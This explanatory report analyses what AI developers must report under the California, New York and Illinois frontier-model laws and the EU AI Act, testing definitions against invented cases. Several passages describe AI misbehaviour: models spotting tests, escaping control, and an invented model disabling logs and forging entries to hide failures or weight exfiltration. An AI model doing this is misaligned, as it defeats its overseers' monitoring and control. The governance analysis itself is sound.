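# Incident Reporting Duties for Developers of General-Purpose AI: What Must Be Reported, and What Sets Off the Duty

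## What is an incident reporting duty, and what are its parts?

An incident reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell a public authority, by a fixed deadline, that something has gone wrong. Airlines, hospitals, drug makers and nuclear operators have had such duties for decades, but governments have only recently extended them to general-purpose AI. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that only China and the European Union had such a mandate in July 2025. China requires providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government, while the EU's rules had not yet taken effect. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts a further 27 operative provisions on reporting serious incidents in its sample,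 which includes India.

### Developers, deployers and users

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, such as drafting letters, writing software and answering medical questions. The developer is the organisation that trains the model. A deployer builds it into a product or service, such as a bank's help desk or a hospital's note-taking tool, and users are the people who work with that product. One company is often both developer and deployer, since most developers also run their own chatbots. People who never used the product can also be harmed, for example by a scammer who clones a relative's voice.

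Developers test their models before release, partly by hiring people to attack them. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that such tests target failures somebody has already anticipated, under controlled conditions. Release brings new kinds of attack, unplanned uses, and behaviour that emerges only in practice. General-purpose models make this worse, because nobody can list in advance everything people will ask of them. Wei and Heim also appeal to normal accident theory, the view in safety science that severe accidents become inevitable over time in complex systems. A newer difficulty is that some models can now tell a test from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release on an international scientific review. Testing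 is still useful, but some of the ways a model fails will become known only after release.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Definitions of an "AI incident" differ mainly on whether harm must have occurred. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the definition now used by the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy states. It defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm may be to health (including mental health), the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm, but has not, is a hazard. Hazards include near misses, which could have caused harm but did not.

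The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that a non-profit group of editors maintains, has a wider definition. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system played a part. The definition includes "alleged" because the editors record what public sources claim and do not rule on whether it is true. "Near harm" means that the system started a chain of events that could readily have hurt someone, and something outside the system broke the chain. A robot moving dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as near harm, but a robot detecting the fault and shutting itself down usually does not, because its safeguard worked. The editors separately classify dangers that have not yet produced any such event as "issues".

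Incident 8 in the database, in which Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights, is only a hazard under the OECD's definition. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives it as a case of near harm, because the cars' behaviour would have caused harm if circumstances on the road had been different. In a case closer to general-purpose AI, a bank employee stops a customer who is about to send money to a scammer with a cloned voice. Atherton and McGregor count that as near harm too. The OECD's wording would make it a hazard, unless the customer's distress was bad enough to count as harm to health.

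In a catalogue of incidents, the definition of "incident" mostly affects how entries are labelled, but in a law it can determine whether anyone has to report at all. With few exceptions, the laws now in force in Europe and the American states require a report only after harm has happened.

### What the public databases hold

Without a duty to report, most of what outsiders know about AI failures comes from the press. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, modelled the AI Incident Database on aviation's accident records and the shared numbering system for software vulnerabilities, and filled it with articles from the popular, trade and academic press. Anyone may submit a report. An editor then decides whether it describes a new event or one already in the database, and whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without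 the AI system. By 13 October 2025, the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*).

The OECD runs a more automated collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how it works. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and if these labels disagree with the event's label, the monitor uses the most common one. The OECD does not verify the articles, and it acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only a subset of actual incidents and hazards.

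Both collections therefore depend on somebody noticing a failure and making it public. Atherton and McGregor expect them to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to under-represent harms inside private organisations. The counts are also hard to interpret. Abraham and colleagues distinguish three things that can raise them: more harm per use, more use, and more press attention. Reports can also be slow to appear, with an average lag of 170 days in the 75 self-driving incidents they examined. People still read the numbers as measurements. When the database's blog announced early in 2026 that fraud with deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) had become "a default business model", the *Guardian* reported it four days later as the finding of a study.

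Developers often know details of an incident that journalists rarely do, such as which version of a model was running, how many people received the same bad answer, and what the logs contain. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* uses the term "detection asymmetry" for the resulting situation, in which developers see the safety problems and also choose whether to report them. A reporting duty removes some of that choice, and how much it removes depends on how the legislature defines the duty's six parts.

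### The six parts of a duty

An invented case can illustrate all six parts. A developer updates its model, and the new version confuses two dosing schedules and recommends a daily dose of a drug that patients should take once a week. A pharmacy chain has built the model into a chatbot for its customers. Over ten days, the chatbot gives 400 people the wrong schedule. Most notice the error or ask a pharmacist, but 30 follow the advice. Four of those 30 go to hospital, and one dies on the ninth day.

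**Who must report.** No single party sees the whole event. The pharmacy has the conversations, the hospital has the patients, and only the developer knows about the update and which other companies received it. Customers will mostly complain to the pharmacy. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer, and 10% told a government agency. A duty that rests on the developer alone therefore works only if the pharmacy forwards complaints to the developer.

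The **trigger** is the event that sets off the duty to report. It can be an outcome (a patient comes to harm), a behaviour of the system (the model gives a dangerous dose), or a breach of procedure (the developer skipped a test before the update). Legislators can also list specific events. In this example, an outcome trigger applies once the first patient falls ill, while a behaviour trigger applies several days earlier, at the first wrong answer, even if a pharmacist catches it. Wei and Heim think it is unclear which approach suits AI.

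The **severity threshold** sets how bad the event must be. A single death would meet a threshold of one death but not a threshold of fifty. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested a trial set of criteria on ten real or constructed AI incidents. They argue that a phrase like "serious harm to a person's health" gives developers nothing they can measure in their own data. They prefer the approach of the EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms, which set figures for several measures, including more than 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours' duration and more than €100,000 in losses. Under criteria like these, the ten days of wrong answers would count in the assessment before anyone had proved an injury.

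**What knowledge starts the clock.** Suppose a customer complains on day three, a hospital doctor calls on day six, the developer's engineers reproduce the error on day eight, and on day twenty they trace it to the update. The law could start the clock at any of these points, depending on whether it requires awareness of a complaint, a reasonable suspicion or an established cause. But the cause may never be established. Paeth and colleagues note that a causal claim rests on a counterfactual (would the patient have taken the wrong dose anyway?) and that the logs needed to settle it may be incomplete or lost. Requiring proof also gives a company a reason to delay its investigation. A regulator cannot assume that automated monitors will report an incident. In one study of cloud services for generative AI, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people reported 38.3% of the incidents.

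**Deadline and content.** The sooner a report is due, the less complete it can be. Wei and Heim suggest reporting severe incidents in phases, with a short notice soon after discovery, so that the government can decide whether to respond, and amendments as the investigation proceeds. The pharmacy's first notice might give the drug, the wrong schedule, the model version and whether the chatbot is still running. The cause and the number of people harmed can follow. Existing forms differ in what they cover at first. Sidhu and colleagues find that the European Commission's template initially covers only what went wrong and the likely cause, whereas the OECD's covers from the outset whether the system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and whether over-reliance, misuse or human error played a part.

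**Who receives the report, and who sees it.** The AI regulator, the medicines regulator and the health ministry all have some claim to this report. A single contact point could take reports of many kinds and route each to the right agency, as the US Coast Guard's National Response Center does. Who else may read the report is a separate choice. Other pharmacies need a warning at once, but the full report may hold patients' records and details of the AI model that the developer wants to keep from competitors. A regulatory report goes to an authority and, unlike a public disclosure, may stay secret.

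### Three purposes, three thresholds

The right setting for each part depends on what the reports are for. One purpose is emergency response, where the authority needs to know while it can still limit the damage, so potential severity matters much more than certainty. Gomez and colleagues would require a report before any confirmed harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. They cite as precedent the World Health Organization's smallpox rule, which requires a country to report even a single case. Applied to the chatbot, this reasoning favours a report as soon as the developer confirms the wrong dose and knows that other companies run the same version.

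Reporting meant for learning needs a much lower threshold and a longer deadline. Most failures hurt nobody but can still reveal a fault that will later hurt someone. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents led to no harm and under 1% to major harm. The best-known system for collecting such events is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which American pilots, controllers and other aviation staff report voluntarily. NASA, which does not regulate the airlines, runs the system and removes names from the reports. With some exceptions, the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. But when the American railways copied it, only 23 of some 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers, who compete hard and guard their technical details, would be much more willing.

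Accountability, the third purpose, means holding a company responsible for harm it has caused. This requires a named company, harm serious enough to justify a penalty, and reasonable evidence that the company caused it, so the threshold is high and reporting is compulsory. The threat of penalties also undermines learning, because staff who expect a fine for an event that hurt nobody have reason not to report it. Wei and Heim report that systems serving both aims are rare. Aviation separates them. According to *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022), operators in the United States must always report accidents, which involve death, injury or substantial damage, while reporting lesser incidents is mostly voluntary. India's AI guidelines favour learning over accountability by proposing a national incident database in which reports carry no threat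 of penalty.

A legislature that writes a single duty with a single threshold therefore chooses among the purposes, even if it doesn't mean to. If the threshold is a death, the authority hears of the pharmacy chatbot on day nine at the earliest. It then has a case it can pursue, but the advice has been wrong for more than a week. The rule also would not have required a report of the same fault at another pharmacy where no one died because every customer happened to check the label.

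## What must frontier developers report to California, New York and Illinois?

None of the three American state laws, as written, seems to require a report about the pharmacy chatbot, although a patient died. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require developers to report only a "critical safety incident", which covers a few extreme events but not dangerous advice given by mistake.

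Legislators in New York and Illinois took the term from California. The definitions in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive's copy of the statute, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* differ only in punctuation. Summaries of the laws are less reliable than the statutes themselves. Capitol News Illinois (2026), covering the signing of SB 315 in July, gave one threshold as $1 million in property damage, but the statute sets it at $1 billion. It also wrote that developers must report incidents that "could cause harm", but with one exception they must report only incidents that have caused it.

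### The three categories that require harm

One category concerns model weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. A developer must report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised changes or copying, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". A single injured person is enough, and the injury need not be serious. Financial loss doesn't count. SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers has a wider definition of "critical safety incident", which includes weight theft that causes property loss. That definition only helps determine which employees the chapter protects, and does not extend the developer's duty to report.

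Another category is loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury". None of the statutes defines loss of control. The phrase clearly fits a model that copies itself to outside servers or keeps running after its operators try to stop it. It does not fit the pharmacy chatbot well, because that model did what its users asked but gave a wrong answer. A prosecutor could argue that a developer has lost control of any model that behaves in ways the developer did not intend, but under that reading almost every malfunction that injured someone would be reportable. Legislators are unlikely to have meant that, since they wrote such narrow categories elsewhere.

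The remaining harm category is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Catastrophic risk has its own definition, with a condition about size and a condition about means. The risk must be that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of the following:

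- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The risk must be foreseeable, and the statutes exclude information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm done by a combination of software if the developer's model did not materially contribute to it. Property can be intangible, so destroyed data can count towards the $1 billion, but a fall in a company's share price cannot.

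The condition about means excludes many events. If the pharmacy's wrong schedule had killed 60 people, the deaths would have exceeded the threshold of 50, but the event would not have qualified because mistaken medical advice is not on the list.

It is less certain how the size condition applies to a real event. A catastrophic risk is by definition a risk of harm on this scale, so the natural reading is that it has materialised only once more than 50 people are dead or seriously injured, or losses have passed $1 billion. A regulator could argue that the risk has also materialised, in part, when a poison attack kills ten people but could have killed hundreds, and the wording does not rule this out. However, the developer decides first whether to report, and its lawyers would probably take the natural reading.

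### Deceiving the developer

The exception to the harm requirement covers a model that deceives the company that made it. Every one of these elements must be present:

- The system is a frontier model, trained with more than 10^26 operations.
- It "uses deceptive techniques". The statutes don't define these.
- It uses them against its own developer. Lying to a user, or to a company that has built the model into a product, does not count.
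- It does so "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer. The word "to" suggests a purpose, and people disagree about whether a model can have one.
- It does so "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".
- It does so "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The exemption for evaluations covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. Developers run such tests regularly, and if they had to report every deception that resulted, the regulator would receive many reports of planned experiments. A developer cannot rely on the exemption if a model tricks its monitoring software during a test of the model's programming skill.

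The last element limits the category most. It incorporates the full definition of catastrophic risk, including the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and the list of means, although no such harm has to have occurred yet. "Materially increased" also implies a comparison, but the statutes set no baseline. A developer could reach different answers by comparing the model with its predecessor, with rival models, or with the developer's own estimate from before release.

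### Three invented events

**Stolen weights, no injury.** Suppose an intruder copies a frontier model's weights and no one is hurt. The developer does not have to report the theft to any of the three states. The weights category and two others require harm, and the deception category covers deception by the model, not by a human thief.

If somebody later uses the stolen copy to disable a hospital's equipment and a patient is injured, the theft becomes reportable. But the duty begins only when the developer learns of the injury and connects it with the theft, which may never happen. The copy runs on someone else's machines and sends no logs back, and the attackers have no reason to name the model they used. A state told of the theft at once could warn hospitals or police, but the present wording gives it no right to be told before the damage occurs.

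Suppose a criminal directs an AI agent to attack a freight company, and the agent, working alone, breaks in and destroys shipping records worth $200 million. The statutes list cyberattacks conducted without meaningful human oversight, but the loss is a fifth of the $1 billion threshold. Six such attacks on six companies would cause $1.2 billion in losses, yet the developer would still have nothing to report unless they counted as a single incident, a term the statutes do not define. Some of the losses might also be excluded, because the destroyed records are property but sales lost during the disruption may not be.

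Even if the attack delayed a shipment of medicine and injured a patient, the developer might not have to report it. The relevant category is a loss of control that causes bodily injury, and it is hard to say that anyone lost control of an agent that did what the criminal wanted. An agent that attacked the same company against everyone's instructions and caused the same injury would fit the category much better. In a real case, California officials said that the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, did not meet the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

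Suppose a developer uses its own model to maintain its computer systems, and engineers discover that the model has been switching off part of the logging and writing false entries to cover the gap. Nobody had set this up as a test. The model has deceived its developer to defeat monitoring, so the duty to report depends on whether the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Whether a developer must report a model's deception depends on what the model was hiding. If it hid a failed software test to make its task look finished, the developer could reasonably conclude that the episode shows poor reliability but no added danger of mass death. If it hid an attempt to copy its weights to an outside server, the case for reporting is much stronger, because evading the developer's control is one of the listed means of causing harm. Even then, someone has to judge that the escape could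 lead to harm on the required scale, and two careful developers could disagree about this after reading the same logs.

A developer that reports an event must explain why it thinks the event qualifies, but one that decides not to report has no duty to record its reasons. The state can also learn of an event from others. Members of the public can file reports in all three states, and SB 53 and SB 315 protect employees who handle incident risks if they tell the attorney general about a violation. Every three months by default, large developers must also send each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The false log entries might appear in one of these summaries, but only if the developer thought them important enough to include.

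### Who reports, how fast and to whom

The duty falls on every frontier developer, including one whose revenue is too low to make it "large". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), for example, wrongly describes the duty as one for large frontier developers. The mistake is understandable, because in each state the fines for failing to report apply only to large developers.

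None of these laws requires deployers to report incidents, so a hospital that sees a model harm its patients need not, under them, tell the state or the developer. California and Illinois encourage, but do not require, frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models. The laws do not cover developers that have only smaller models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this leaves out a serious danger. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers, in which publicly available models running on local machines powered a computer worm that adapted its strategy as it spread. New York's law also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, though this will rarely exclude the leading commercial models.

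| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
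| Who receives the ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and the Attorney General |
| Highest fine, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

When the reporting deadline starts running may matter more than how long it is. Suppose police tell a developer on day one that attackers who injured a hospital patient seem to have used a stolen copy of its model. On day three, engineers find that files from the attack match the model. On day twelve, a full analysis confirms it. In New York and Illinois, the developer probably has a reasonable belief that an incident occurred on day three, so its report is due by day six. California's SB 53 does not mention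 reasonable belief, and a developer could argue that it "discovered" the incident only on day twelve, which would move the deadline to day 27. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) also describes the California law as requiring a report only once an incident has definitely taken place.

The 24-hour rule is also narrow, because it covers only critical safety incidents that the developer finds pose an imminent risk to life. If a model has not yet hurt anyone but is about to, the rule applies only if the model has also deceived its developer in the required way. The developer sends the warning to whichever authority suits the event, such as the police, which need not be the office that handles ordinary reports.

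Reports can be very short. The states' reporting forms must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) does not require a developer to give the model's version, the number of people harmed, the suspected cause or the steps it has taken, or to say whether the model is still running. If the developer learns more, it "may" file an amended report, and the other two laws have the same rule. These omissions are serious for an authority that wants to limit damage still in progress, though it can ask the developer for the missing details.

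The fines are small for the companies that face them. A large frontier developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so California's maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue. A missed report would probably hurt such a company more through lawsuits and damage to its reputation than through fines. The same maximum applies when a large developer breaks its own published safety framework, which must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A developer that promised in its framework to report near misses could therefore be fined for not doing so, even though the law doesn't require such reports. In Illinois, the reporting duty starts with the rest of the act in 2027, but the framework rules don't start until 2028.

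### How New York's definition became narrower

New York's legislature first passed a bill that would have covered the stolen weights. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) preserves the original wording, in which the reportable event was a "safety incident". This could be a known case of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 people dead or seriously injured or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through serious crimes by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. It could also be any of several events in which nobody had yet come to harm:

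- a model acting on its own in ways that no user had requested;
- the theft, escape, accidental release or malicious use of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a model.

Events of these kinds counted only if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". That condition would have excluded many trivial cases, but it did not require an injury. A developer whose weights had gone to a hostile government would have had to report it within 72 hours. The false log entries would also have been more likely to qualify, because the bill did not require anyone to show that the model had used deception.

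The original was narrower in some ways. It applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training frontier models, and its casualty threshold was twice the current one. The most important change is that the duty no longer covers the events without harm.

According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened either to replace the text of New York's RAISE Act with that of California's SB 53 or to veto the bill. Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then agreed that she would sign the original and the legislature would pass a second bill to rewrite it. Hochul signed the first bill in December 2025 and, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026), the second on 27 March 2026. The maximum fine fell from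 $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

Hochul's proposal had California's 15-day deadline, but legislators won a return to 72 hours, with reasonable belief as the test. Route Fifty describes this as a significant reversal. Developers will so have to report the same short list of events to New York sooner than to California.

New York's new office may be able to add to the list of reportable incidents without another vote by the legislature. The New York State Senate's text of the second bill lets the office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency, including information that developers learn after a critical safety incident. It is uncertain whether the office could use this power to require reports of model weight theft that causes no harm, because a developer could object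 that the legislature had removed that requirement.

California's law grants no equally broad power. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy, and lists enough reporting on serious incidents among the things California still has to secure. The current definition of a critical safety incident serves that aim poorly because most of the evidence it can produce will arrive after someone has been hurt.

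### Federal standards and the White House

All three laws let a federal standard take the place of the state's reporting rules. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and whose rules for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard. It complies with California's reporting rules as long as it follows that standard, and violates state law if it does not.

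A guidance document can qualify, so voluntary federal advice could become binding on a developer that chose this route. California could also receive no incident reports from that developer, because the federal standard need not require any report to the state. New York avoids this by requiring developers to send it copies of their federal reports at the same time. Illinois has a stricter test for the federal standard, which must also require independent audits of a developer's risk assessments and incident reporting. A developer that meets such a standard is treated as complying with the whole Illinois act, not only the part on incidents.

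No comparable federal duty exists yet. Duball reported on 30 September 2026, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball describes it as a self-regulatory plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. A separate voluntary framework for testing models was complete in August but still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

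In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had failed to load a practice copy of a government form, found the real one on a State Department website, and filed 20 incomplete visa applications over the summer. Later that month, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the president's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for doing so, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. On the facts Hoefer gives, none of the state laws would have required a report of the visa applications, since nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive Anthropic.

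The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but the warning did not create a legal duty with a definition, a deadline and a fine. By mid-November, according to the software company Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the task force was instead offering an incentive by advising agencies to limit for 12 months the liability of companies that report critical incidents voluntarily. At the end of that month, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding for themselves how, when and what to report.

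If Michael's process became a standard covering all incidents, including those without injuries, it would be broader than anything the states require. California and New York could then designate it, provided it was aimed at catastrophic risk and its deadlines were at least as strict as their own. Illinois could do so only if the standard also required independent audits.

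## What must be reported under the EU AI Act?

If the pharmacy chatbot had operated in Europe, the developer of its model would probably have had to report the patient's death. The EU's AI Act places this duty on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", its class of the most capable models. It presumes a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in the American state laws. *Article 55* requires these developers to monitor and record serious incidents, and to report what they know about each one, along with possible remedies, "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

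According to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before the duty took effect. Until the 2027 deadline, a developer may not have to report a death linked to one of those older models.

The low computing threshold could eventually cover far more developers than intended. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers incidents. In a statement published with the chapter, the independent experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 developers would have these obligations. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to use its power to update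 the threshold.

### Four kinds of harm

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
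- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU definition is much broader than the American definition of a critical safety incident. One death is enough to qualify, whether the model helped to make a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or gave bad medical advice. The destruction of $200 million in shipping records would very likely count as serious harm to property, although it fell short of the American threshold of $1 billion.

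The Act gives no figures for "serious", however, so developers have to judge smaller losses and injuries for themselves. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, which covers a security incident known as "RubyGems", describes the law as not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had filed no formal report.

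The wording on fundamental rights has no severity threshold. If a recruitment tool breaches EU equality law by rejecting one applicant because of her ethnic origin, that is a serious incident on a literal reading. The developer of the underlying model would rarely hear of such a case, because the applicant herself may not know why she was rejected.

The wording on infrastructure is much stricter, because a disruption must be both serious and irreversible. Engineers can usually restore a power grid or hospital network within days, so a developer could argue that a three-day blackout was reversible. The developer would still have to report any deaths the blackout caused.

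A developer that did not report the pharmacy death would be taking a considerable legal risk, because Article 55 simply requires reports of "serious incidents", and Article 3(49) names death first among the harms. The developer could also defend its silence by arguing that the whole duty concerns systemic risks, which the Act defines as specific to the most advanced capabilities, and that much weaker models can confuse two dosing schedules. The experts who led the drafting of the code give this argument some support, because they asked the Commission to state that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

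### What "directly or indirectly" requires

The word "indirectly" means that other people's decisions can come between the AI system and the harm. The patient chose to follow the chatbot's advice, and the pharmacy could have checked it, but the death still resulted indirectly from the wrong answer. The code likewise calls for developers to describe the whole chain of events, including the model's outputs that led to the incident "directly or indirectly".

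Article 3(49) is less clear about where the chain of causation ends. For example, a model might write a convincing message for a fraudster, whose victim then transfers her company's savings. The company fails, and an employee who loses his job becomes seriously ill. The American statutes count a catastrophic harm only if the model "materially" contributed to it. Article 3(49) does not contain that word, so the text does not clearly exclude the employee's illness, though few regulators would expect a report about it.

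The chain of events must also begin with an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system". A model that writes a fraudulent message on request has not malfunctioned, and the Act does not define "incident" separately, so it is unclear whether such misuse counts. The code suggests that it can, because a developer's analysis of the cause must cover any "circumventions" of its safeguards as well as failures.

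Under the code, developers must report harm if they "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that their model caused it, even if they have not proved the link. A developer therefore gains little by delaying its investigation. The code also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal compares this with the EU's data breach rules, under which a report does not automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

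### Applying the definition to models

Article 3(49) refers to AI systems, while Article 55 binds the developers of models. A model is a component, and a chatbot or an agent that uses it is a system. The mismatch usually makes no difference, because a model harms people through some system. *Recital 115*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, connects the two by describing a serious incident caused by the development or use of a model. The code's test is likewise whether the "involvement" of the developer's model led to the harm.

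The mismatch matters more when a model causes harm before its release. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. If a model escapes from a test and damages another company's computers, its developer could therefore argue that the Act did not yet apply.

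That argument is weaker if the developer already uses the model internally. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a developer can place a model on the market by building it into its own system and putting that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. A model that writes a developer's production code could thus fall under the Act before any customer has used it.

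The code applies "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release, so developers that sign it may have promised to report more than the Act requires. Lawyers have not settled what the Act itself requires. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the Act required a report that OpenAI submitted.

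### The separate duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as tools for sorting job applicants or grading students, to report serious incidents, whether or not they train their own models. People often confuse this duty with the one in Article 55. If a recruitment tool that uses another company's model discriminates against applicants, the tool's maker would report under Article 73, and the model's developer under Article 55.

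The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 73*, normally gives providers at most 15 days to report. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. These limits resemble those for medical devices. The reporting period can start when a deployer learns of the incident, even if the provider does not yet know. Providers must then investigate, and until they have told the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

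Reports under Article 73 normally go to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, makes an exception for many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. These providers report to the AI Office, which passes the information to a national authority. If the pharmacy chatbot counted as a medical device, Article 73 would require reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, and the death would fall under the rules for medical devices. The model's developer would still have its own duty under Article 55.

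The amendments postponed many rules for high-risk systems but did not change the start date of Article 73, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It probably binds almost nobody yet, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Article 111 also exempts most systems already on the market when those rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. A provider could therefore argue that no system it sells today is subject to Article 73.

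The European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance for Article 73 in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The final version had still not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum, a research organisation, reviewed the timetable in summer 2026 (*The AI Act Implementation Timeline*). The draft does not cover the duty in Article 55, but it may still influence how the AI Office reads "serious incident", since both duties use the same definition.

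### What the code of practice adds

Commitment 9 of the code of practice has four measures. They set out methods for finding incidents, the contents of reports and reporting deadlines in days, none of which Article 55 specifies.

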